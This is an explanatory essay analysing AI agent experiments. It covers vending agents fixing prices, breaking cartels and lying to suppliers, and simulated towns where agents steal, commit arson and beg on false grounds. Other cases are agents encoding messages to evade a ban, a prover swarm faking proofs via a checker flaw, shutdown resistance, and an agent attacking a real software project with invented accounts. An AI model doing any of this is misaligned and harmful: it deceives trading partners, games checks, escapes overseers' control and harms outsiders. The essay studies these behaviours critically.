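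The two decisions suggest an agent that colludes when it expects no punishment. That would be planning in the sense used here, because a predicted punishment decides the action. But an agent can also treat "against the rules" as a reason in itself, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. Andon Labs could test which explanation is right by keeping a rule against collusion and telling the agent that nobody checks. An agent that avoids collusion only because it predicts punishment should then start colluding.

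Opus 4.8 also ran its business poorly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did, and it kept its Coke price well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. Its cleaner record may partly reflect this weaker play.

Claude Fable 5, released in June, returned to the earlier behavior. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in a different business simulation, which the company uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more chances to make a deal. Even after accounting for the number of emails, it wrote about coordination more than twice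 as often.

One of Fable 5's plans was to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate his prices. The early steps make sense only because of the later ones, so this is better evidence of planning than a single remark about colluding.

### A price floor of $2.15

The July round put Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia and the Japanese technology site TechFeed both describe what happened when Sol proposed a price floor:

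1. Sol suggests that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The drinks cost the sellers $1.50 each.
2. The others agree.
3. Sol immediately lowers its own price to $2.14.
4. Opus 5's water sales fall to zero overnight. It accuses Sol of manipulation but doesn't report it.
5. The next day, Opus 5 also goes down to $2.14.
6. Sol asks the management to intervene and to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Suppose 30 people a day want a drink, they all choose the cheapest machine, and they divide equally when prices are equal. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 10 drinks at a profit of $0.65 each and makes $6.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14 instead, Sol sells all 30 drinks and makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If both rivals match the new price the next day and everyone stays there, each seller makes $6.40 a day. Sol then loses ten cents a day compared with the agreement, and would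 take 127 days to lose the first day's gain. But if the cut starts a price war that drives the price down to cost, Sol loses $6.50 a day, which cancels the gain within two days. Whether Sol benefits from breaking the agreement therefore depends on how the others respond.

On a planning account, the proposal and the price cut were parts of one scheme. Sol needed its rivals to stay at $2.15 so that it could take their customers while giving up only a cent per bottle. The complaint also fits this account, since it took one email and might have removed a competitor.

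The behaviour is also familiar from stories about business, in which somebody proposes a gentlemen's agreement, cheats on it and then protests when others cheat. A model continuing such a story could make all of these moves without working out what any of them would earn. An even simpler possibility is that Sol meant to keep to the price floor when it proposed it, but then followed a habit of charging a cent less than the competition when it next set its prices.

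Sol's reasoning could help decide between these accounts, particularly if it mentioned $2.14 before the proposal went out. Inc. Russia and TechFeed report Sol's offers, prices and complaint, but quote none of its reasoning. If Sol was planning, its reasoning during the price cut should include predictions of what customers and rivals would do, and its later reasoning should describe Opus 5's response as either expected or contrary to its prediction.

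Changing the market would be a stronger test. If customers ignored price differences of less than 20 cents, a one-cent cut would gain nothing. A planner would then cut by more or leave its price alone, while an agent acting out the story might still charge $2.14. Andon Labs could also check in its existing logs whether agents break agreements more often in December. Unlike the agents that kept prices high without communicating, the vending agents know when their game ends, and near the end of the year a betrayed partner has little time to retaliate. Agents that look that far ahead should break more agreements then.

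There is more evidence about Opus 5. It offered to end the price-cutting, but TechFeed reports that Opus 5 described in its trace appearing cooperative while continuing to cut prices on the most profitable products. This breach would count as premeditated under the measure Shi and colleagues used for broken promises. The choice of products also makes economic sense, because winning a sale is worth most where the margin is highest. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi faced low prices from both rivals. This silence is consistent with planning, but Opus 5 could also have forgotten to tell Kimi.

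Opus 5's legal reasoning looks less calculated. It rejected another price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Yet it proposed that the sellers divide the products among themselves, which can violate the same law. Perhaps it connected the law with the words "price floor" but not with dividing products.

### Later models that refuse cartels but lie to suppliers

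In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, and reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

However, all three lied to suppliers. The study counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rules out most honest memory lapses, which the experiments on promises often could not rule out.

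There is unusually good evidence of how Opus 5.5 produced one of its lies. Working alone, it wanted a lower price from a new supplier. In its trace, it described starting from the prices it had agreed with another distributor, which were about 1.2 times a benchmark, and setting its counter-offers at about 0.95 times that benchmark. It then sent the supplier a list of prices that its previous distributor had supposedly charged. Dividing 0.95 by 1.2 gives 0.79, and every price on the list was between 0.78 and 0.80 times what Opus 5.5 had really paid. A faulty memory is unlikely to produce nearly the same discount on every product. The match is also a reason to believe the trace, because the method described there produces the numbers that Opus 5.5 sent. The match doesn't show how much Opus 5.5 had thought about the supplier's reply.

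Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of not telling suppliers about duplicate shipments. A researcher could delete that note and see whether the model still doesn't report the next one.

### Whether the tactics paid

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the July runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Sol still finished first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 had about $3,200. The table compares what four of these models and Opus 5 earned alone and in the Arena. The July Arena balances are rounded figures from TechFeed, and the other figures come from Andon Labs.

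| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% | Cartels in all six games, 11 agreements broken |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% | Proposed a floor, two agreements broken |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | No collusion |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | No collusion, but lied to rivals |
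| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | Rejected collusion about thirty times |

The model that made and broke the most deals lost the largest share of its income when it faced competitors, and the model that kept refusing deals lost the smallest. This doesn't prove that cartels are bad for business, because the two rounds had different rivals. A cartel also helps all its members, so comparing their final balances can't show how much any of them gained from it. Andon Labs would have to run the same three models with email switched off to measure that.

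The June round gave a similar result. Fable 5 proposed every cartel and finished behind both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which joined none. Andon Labs had used GPT-5.5 as its example of a model that scores well without misconduct, and GPT-5.5 quoted accurate prices to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the best single-agent score in the September comparison, $15,515.

Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 per run, roughly a quarter of the $400 by which Opus 5 lost.

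Some lies worked. In one single-agent run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, which was about 26% lower than what Opus 5.5 had been paying. Suppliers in the simulation can't check prices with one another, whereas a real wholesaler might know what its competitors charge.

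### Few runs, chosen excerpts and a suspected simulation

The number of runs is small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form a cartel, a gap as large as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would appear about one time in ten. More runs would be expensive, because a single-agent year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, and an Arena game needs several agents.

The total number of agreements each model made is also not given, so the counts of broken agreements can't show which model was less trustworthy. With hypothetical totals of 40 agreements for Opus 5 and four for Sol, Sol would have broken half of its agreements and Opus 5 just over a quarter.

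Andon Labs chose the excerpts from millions of words of output, and TechFeed notes that part of the company's business is finding behaviour that standard safety tests miss. An excerpt can show that something happened, but not how often it happened or whether the agent wrote similar things in runs where it then behaved well.

Andon Labs also goes beyond its evidence when it describes motives. It writes that models "want to do bad behavior" if training rewards it but don't like to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalise. Its main example is a run in which Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The shift resembles rationalisation, but Fable 5 may no longer have had its earlier verdict in its context, because long runs exceed what a model can read at once and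 the harness condenses older text. Andon Labs later checked whether models still had the truth in context when they lied, and it could do the same for abandoned principles. Lost text can't explain every case, though, since Fable 5 sometimes called a deal "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

Many of the agents also suspected or knew that the business was simulated, which can make their conduct worse or better. Fable 5 thought it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and an agent that believes nobody can get hurt may lie as freely as an honest person does in poker. Opus 4.8 wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed in, and this seems to have sometimes deterred it from colluding. Because the effect can go either way, readers can't assume that real behaviour would be better or worse than in the logs.

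Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the results are not harmless just because they come from a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, he says that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. The worry is reasonable, because an agent that treats people honestly only when it thinks they are real will do harm when it mistakes real people for simulated ones. But we can't infer from this how an agent would behave in a real shop. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems compete to make the most profit from real online businesses. The businesses on display had made a handful of sales at most and were losing money. They include a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, which have little reason to fix prices with each other.

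Ambiguous instructions are another possible explanation for this behavior. An agent told that only its balance counts may conclude that its employer wants it to treat the year as a contest. Opus 4.8 reasoned in much the same way when it inferred that because it could message its competitors, it was also free to coordinate prices with them. Adding an explicit ban on price agreements would test this explanation, but the ban would need careful wording. When Keppo and colleagues told their pricing agents to avoid collusion, the agents overcorrected and sold almost at cost.

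### What agents do without a menu of moves

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researcher lists "defect" as a possible move, but nobody had listed what Opus 5 did in July. It started wholesaling, which was not its job, offered its rivals discounts if they accepted its retail prices, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although the test allowed only one. Sol tried to use the complaints procedure against a competitor that had copied Sol's own breach. A researcher listing possible moves in advance would probably have missed some of these.

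The Arena also combines tasks that researchers usually study separately in laboratory games. An agent has to remember a deal for weeks, decide whether to tell its partner that the deal is over, and keep its machine stocked in the meantime. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs' findings don't contradict this, because its agents had a profit target, competitors and management that never acted, and deception may depend on that combination.

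Nobody can calculate the best reply in the Arena, but researchers can test specific decisions from the logs, such as Sol's cut to $2.14. Andon Labs could restart the simulation just after the rivals accept the price floor, give Sol different forecasts of how they will respond to a cut, and see what it charges for water.

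## Large groups of agents: simulated towns and a hundred theorem provers

The vending agents faced only a few rivals at a time, so a reader of the logs could follow a single deal from the first email to the breach. Ten or a hundred agents running for hours or weeks produce too many messages to follow this way. Accounts of them usually describe what "the town" or "the swarm" did without explaining where the behaviour came from. A hundred agents may act alike because each worked out the same move, because they all read the same prompt, or because one agent found something that worked and the others copied it.

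Simulated towns of language model agents go back to Smallville, which Park and colleagues built at Stanford in 2023. Its inhabitants, called generative agents, each kept a running record of their experiences, scored each memory by importance, and turned memories into more general reflections. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues describe a larger successor they built at Emergence AI, a New York company that sells agents to businesses.

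### Ten agents in a town

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same buildings, rules and characters. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Each agent had a name, a list of personality traits and a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. It kept memories and a diary, had more than 120 tools, and could propose laws and vote on them. Each agent constantly lost energy and died if its energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

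The table gives the outcomes. Most of the crime totals come from press reports: Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* for the Gemini and Grok towns, Euronews (2026) for the GPT-5-mini town, and Newswav's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* for the higher of the two mixed-town figures. The other numbers come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Violations flagged by a classifier | Confirmed deceptions |
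|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1,018 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | 414 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 600 | 12 |

A recorded crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. The classifier, another language model that read every action, produced higher totals because it also counted failed attempts and diary entries that mentioned a crime. The stricter count is better but not quite consistent. The 237 crimes in the mixed town include a threat, which the paper's definition excludes, and the paper gives two different totals for arsons by an agent called Flora, 28 and 56.

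Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told several neighbours in writing that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The count exaggerates the number of schemes, because the same plea to five neighbours counts as five lies. Claude's agents also had 15 days in which to lie, while Grok's had four. Still, the pleas are a better candidate for strategy formation than most of the crimes, because nothing in the prompt suggested begging on false grounds and agents needed credits to stay alive.

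Grok's town had 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's had 683 in 15, about 46 a day in both, although press reports contrasted the extinction in Grok's town with the crime wave in Gemini's. The towns differed more in theft. Avaz lists 71 thefts for Grok. Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for Gemini, which leaves 65 thefts over the whole run, so Grok's agents stole about four times as often. A thief takes up to ten credits, and an agent without credits can't recharge, so theft could have killed some of Grok's agents. But theft leaves the thief with more credits, so it doesn't easily explain why all ten died. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes and died because they failed to look after themselves, although the prompt warned them in capital letters that they would die. Grok's agents may also have failed to look after themselves.

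### What the prompt had already suggested

Agents had to maintain an "influence" level. The prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to raise it, then reminded agents that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description instructed agents to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which invites a model to consider what its character would do. The first fight in Grok's town was between the conflict mediator, whose role called for "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist, whose role included the words "Take what you can".

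Some of the admirable behaviour also came from the prompt. The resource strategist's role included creating taxes, penalties and an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive". On the first day in Claude's town, the resource strategist proposed an "Inaction Tax", which the others passed. Since the prompt had suggested both the tax and the fight, neither is a clear example of strategy formation. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish simulations of emergent behaviour, in which agents have no assigned roles, from role-based interaction, and these towns are closer to the second kind.

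The company tends to leave the prompt out of its explanations. In Newswav's report, its researchers say that over long periods agents "begin exploring the boundaries of their environments". The prompt included instructions for every agent to explore the city and for the one called World Explorer to "push boundaries". According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers also attribute the crimes to the ample time agents had to develop personalities. However, five agents in Grok's town had committed violations by the end of the first day.

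The towns all had the same prompt, so it can't explain why they differed. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say that the broad outcome was consistent, but they report only one run per town and don't claim to rank the models. They also used cheaper versions of the models, and the version of Grok they used does not reason before acting. That may explain some of its violence, and a stronger version of Grok might have behaved differently.

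In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Avaz compares them to Bonnie and Clyde. They began a romance (the prompt had urged agents to "hug, kiss, flirt") and burned buildings, and one finally voted for its own deletion. A third Gemini agent committed only three crimes, so the model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, committed three offences there, while the other committed none. There were no offences in Claude's own town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct partly depends on the norms of those around it. But all three offences were against Flora, which had twice burned down Kade's home, so this looks more like retaliation than the adoption of local norms. Nobody burned houses in Claude's own town, so Kade had no occasion to retaliate there.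 Adding one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents would show whether provocation is enough to make them commit offences.

The evidence from Grok is also hard to interpret. Its agents' violation rate fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the role of conflict mediator had gone to Gemini. Crimes in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest restraint as one possible reason, while Newswav gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

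### Private language and concealment

Emergence released the results of a second experiment, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. It ran eight towns for 16 days, again with ten agents in each, and used newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that the researchers also staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Grok's town again died out on the fourth day, which supports the claim that this outcome was not due to chance, although the second experiment used a newer Grok model.

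Most of the coverage was about how the agents wrote to each other, under headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists some of the phrases:

| Town | Phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | "clean null" | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |
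| Claude Opus 4.8 | "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| Mixed | "cold read" | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | "ledger remembers who" | A reminder that actions stay on record | Nearly 5,000 |

These are ordinary English words with agreed meanings. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which is hard to understand without knowing that "cold hands" were independent reviewers. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) calls this compression rather than a cipher, and that seems right. Staff in hospital wards and newsrooms develop similar shorthand to save time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that compressed signals make coordination between AI agents more efficient but harder for people to read.

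The software around the models may have added to the effect. In the first experiment, each agent's prompt contained summaries of its past conversations, so the agent could copy any shorthand in them. The prompt also included an instruction not to mention tools or inner workings in speech, which would lead agents to use other words. If the second experiment kept these features, they could produce strange vocabulary even if the agents weren't trying to hide anything. Researchers could test this by running the towns without the summaries or the instruction.

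Similar compression has appeared elsewhere. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR struggled to read the compressed messages of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In 2017, Facebook's negotiation bots began writing repetitive strings because their training rewarded good deals but not readable English. That shift came from changes to the bots' weights, whereas in the towns a phrase could spread just by agents reading it in messages and reusing it.

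It is also unclear how many of the messages were unreadable. Many reports said that up to 55% of the messages in Gemini's town, 50% in GPT's and more than 40% in Claude's were unintelligible to people. The Insider, a Russian outlet whose journalists read the full report, gives 40%, 35% and 30%. It also says that other language models judged the messages by estimating whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The higher figures may be peaks from the first days. If so, the messages became easier to read later, which doesn't fit the idea that the agents' language gradually became harder for outsiders to understand. In Mistral's town, where agents repeated one slogan thousands of times, usually less than 5% of messages were unclear.

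Concealment is a separate claim with better evidence. According to El Día's *Agentes de IA crean un lenguaje propio y complican el control humano*, agents in Claude's town tried to reach the world outside the simulation, which the rules forbade, and began encoding their messages to get around the ban. The Greek site Gazzetta adds that they stopped using the word "contact". We would expect an agent that wanted to avoid detection to stop naming a forbidden activity while continuing it.

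However, an agent might also drop a word because it thinks the ban covers that word, or because the others have stopped using it. The transcripts could help settle this by showing whether agents kept trying to reach outsiders after the word disappeared, and whether any agent wrote in its diary that it had changed its wording to avoid being caught. When SmarterArticles published its commentary in September, Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not released them. According to The Insider, the report does not treat shared jargon as proof of deliberate concealment.

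Emergence has a commercial interest in how people interpret these results. AI Engineer's *Emergence* describes the company's approach as combining language models with a formally verified control layer, software that checks agents' actions against fixed constraints. After the first experiment, its co-founder Satya Nitta told Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails would keep such systems predictable, and recommended such a safety layer. The experiment did not compare towns with and without one. Blocking the arson tool would have ended arson, but it would not have stopped Claude's agents from begging on false grounds, which they did in ordinary messages.

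In the simulated towns, models with the same roles, tools and suggestive prompt behaved very differently. The town with no crimes had the most confirmed lies, so a low crime count doesn't show that agents are honest. People can also have access to every message and still struggle to follow what agents are doing. But neither experiment establishes that running for weeks causes agents to turn to crime, or that agents coined phrases to shut people out.

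### How one shortcut reached fourteen provers

Google DeepMind's prover experiment shows more clearly how behaviour spreads, because the agents had one task and the researchers could trace one trick. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which they posted on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that they wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating.

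Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how a hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. A program checked their proofs. The prompt included a warning that the organisers would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit. Agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof.

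The run started at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off a trivial statement as a solved problem. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed.

The Next Web's headline figure of 14% is a share of all hundred agents, but only 38 knew about the shortcut, and 37% of those used it. As far as the published account shows, only one agent discovered the shortcut unaided, and the others could read about it. Most of the agents that knew about it refused to use it, which doesn't fit one reading Clark suggests, that agents badly want to find easy ways to cheat and to tell each other about them.

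Prover-theta formed a strategy in a modest sense, since it found a way to earn credit that its instructions had ruled out. An agent that opened prover-theta's file had far less to figure out, because the file was a worked example and language models are very good at producing text like an example they have just read. Such an agent might have understood why the trick worked and what would follow, but it could copy the trick without understanding either.

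The shortcut could also spread without anyone intending it. The library kept whatever passed the checker, whether or not the mathematics was real. Every agent could read the library, including the first accepted fake, and agents copied from it. This is closer to natural selection than to a cartel, which somebody has to propose. Private messages later spread the shortcut further, but an agent has to choose to send a message.

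The library also changed what paid. Suppose an agent thinks that the organisers will reject a fake proof with probability p, and that it will finish an honest proof before another agent claims the problem with probability q. If it cares only about credit, faking is the better choice when

1 − p > q.

At the start, the agent might believe the warning and set p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, which favours honest work because 1 − p is 0.1, less than q. Each fake in the library suggests that the warning was empty, which is a reason to lower p. It also lowers q, because solved problems disappeared from the pool. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.1, faking is a much better choice than honest work.

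The agents' own words fit this account. In a passage from *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quoted by skybrian, one agent wrote that the prompt's threats appeared to be "a bluff", noted that others' fakes were being accepted, and ended with "I joined the race". But an agent that was only copying others could also have written this. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent from the same point with the others' fakes marked as rejected. An agent that was weighing the risk should then go back to honest proofs, while one that was only copying might keep submitting fakes.

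### Agents that complained

The objectors refused to use the shortcut and also campaigned against it. Prover-beta warned other agents privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity was restored. Prover-rho protested on the public board. Several agents, including two that had used the shortcut, proposed technical fixes.

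None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and agents could not dispute a proof or remove one from the library. Prover-beta's boycott is a conditional strategy, like refusing to cooperate until the other player does, but it did not harm the cheaters and left them with one fewer competitor. It made sense only as pressure on the organisers, and prover-beta could not have known that they weren't watching.

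These agents need the same scrutiny as the cheaters. The harness gave them a channel for complaints, and training text is full of indignant whistleblowers. Prover-phi also guessed that the exercise was an alignment test, which may have influenced its behavior. The boycott is harder to explain by the set-up, because nobody had offered it as an option. *The Troy Moment* (2026) provides some independent support. Its agents worked on shared software with an optional message board, and their prompt didn't mention enforcing rules. In one run, a Claude Fable agent turned a limit on the task into a rule for the others and reported a problem, which a Gemini agent then checked.

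All hundred provers ran on the same model, so the split between cheaters and objectors must have come from what each agent had read and done by then, and from the randomness in how models choose words. The group failed even though most of its members did nothing wrong. The 62 agents that never noticed the shortcut kept working on hard problems until there were none left to submit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack the safety properties of its members.

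### What a record of reading can show

A record of which files and messages each agent opened, and when, can separate discovery from copying. Here is an invented extract:

| Agent | Opened a fake proof | Submitted its first fake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | 12:15 | Found the shortcut itself |
| B | 12:19 | 12:22 | Copied it |
| C | 12:31 | 12:24 | Found it independently, or learned of it from a message |
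| D | 12:20 | Never | Saw it and refused |

The record of what A, B and C did shows that removing fakes from the library might have stopped B but not C. Rerunning the experiment without the fakes would test this directly, and would give causal evidence about the library whatever the agents intended. The description "the swarm decided to cheat" would also be consistent with the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to change.

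The record could also show whether the objectors accidentally helped the cheaters, since a warning that explains how a fake proof works also teaches readers how to make one. If several agents submitted their first fake just after reading such a warning, future whistleblowers would do better to report the flaw privately to somebody who can fix it.

A reading record doesn't show why B copied the file and D refused. To find out, researchers could restart both agents many times from the moment they opened the file. If each cheated in about 40% of the reruns, the difference between them was luck. If B nearly always cheated and D almost never did, something earlier in their histories mattered, and researchers could look for it by deleting parts of those histories.

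Outsiders rarely have such records for agents on the open internet. Clark describes an incident in June in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They asked each other for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages, The Insider reports, the agents made backups and told each other where to continue. Changing tactics to keep the channel open is better evidence of a strategy than copying a file from a library. But a wiki's edit history shows only who wrote each page. Without OpenAI's logs of what the agents read, outsiders can't tell whether many agents thought of making backups or one did and the rest followed.

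## Single agents with tools: resisted shutdowns and an attack on a software project

Outsiders could not tell what the agents on the German wiki had read before they posted. A laboratory that runs an agent itself has the whole log and can rerun the agent from an earlier point with one thing changed. Because the model has no memory between calls, the same text puts the agent back in the same position. The model chooses its words partly at random, so researchers run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Fish and colleagues used this method when they put new sentences into pricing agents' plans.

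A replay like this, often called a counterfactual replay, is most useful for testing a proposed innocent explanation of an alarming run. If an agent attacked a stranger because it thought the stranger was part of an exercise, correcting that mistake in the replay should stop the attack.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model next asked for a problem. In some versions, the prompt also included an instruction to allow the shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script meant to switch the computer off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and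 GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

The shutdown would have prevented the models from finishing the maths problems they had been given. Disabling the script is therefore consistent with trying only to complete the task, as well as with self-preservation, which is how many people interpret it.

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind separated the two by telling the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the problems. The resistance disappeared in all three models they tried (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini). When they removed the conflict by just asking the models to shut themselves down, the models always tried to comply. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as showing that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task.

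This is strong evidence against a robust drive for self-preservation in those models, because the shutdown was just as final under the new wording. The models could still have a weak preference for staying switched on that a firm order overrides. Researchers could test for one by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when resisting no longer helps with the task. If an agent still disabled the script, its behaviour would be hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task.

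Schlatter and colleagues agreed that wording matters. In a later version of their paper, they reported that resistance depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt emphasised the instruction to allow shutdown, and on how far the prompt evoked self-preservation. But some models still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If uncertainty about priorities were the whole explanation, one would expect the opposite, since developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also not tested Grok 4 or GPT-5, two of the three models with the highest rates of resistance.

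*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. However, it suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and points out that no model had to cause significant harm to continue. An agent that overrides a shutdown to finish some sums might not do so if it had to injure somebody.

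### An attack on a stranger's software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a more serious result in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's generally available models have. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations.

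Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst run. After the expected methods failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that a project there belonged to the system it had to break into, and submitted malicious code to that project. When the maintainer refused the code, the agent created accounts for invented people and used them to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out.

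UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. Anthropic called the fake accounts a severe form of dishonesty, but said that the agent had no aims of its own and stayed focused on its assigned task throughout.

An obvious excuse for the agent's conduct is that it may have thought the maintainer was fictional. Almost everything else in the exercise was artificial, and the agent had described the maintainer as a "persona". In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the AISI researchers as unsure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Infobae reported that the agent treated the maintainers as part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real, which counts against this excuse.

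### Telling the agent that its target was real

During a long run, the harness periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to test the excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the incident. They produced a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

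The researchers let the agent continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its commands, so the agent could not contact anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted an attack as continuing if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in 3 of 25. These samples are small, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the true rate are about 86% to 100% before the section was added and 3% to 31% after.

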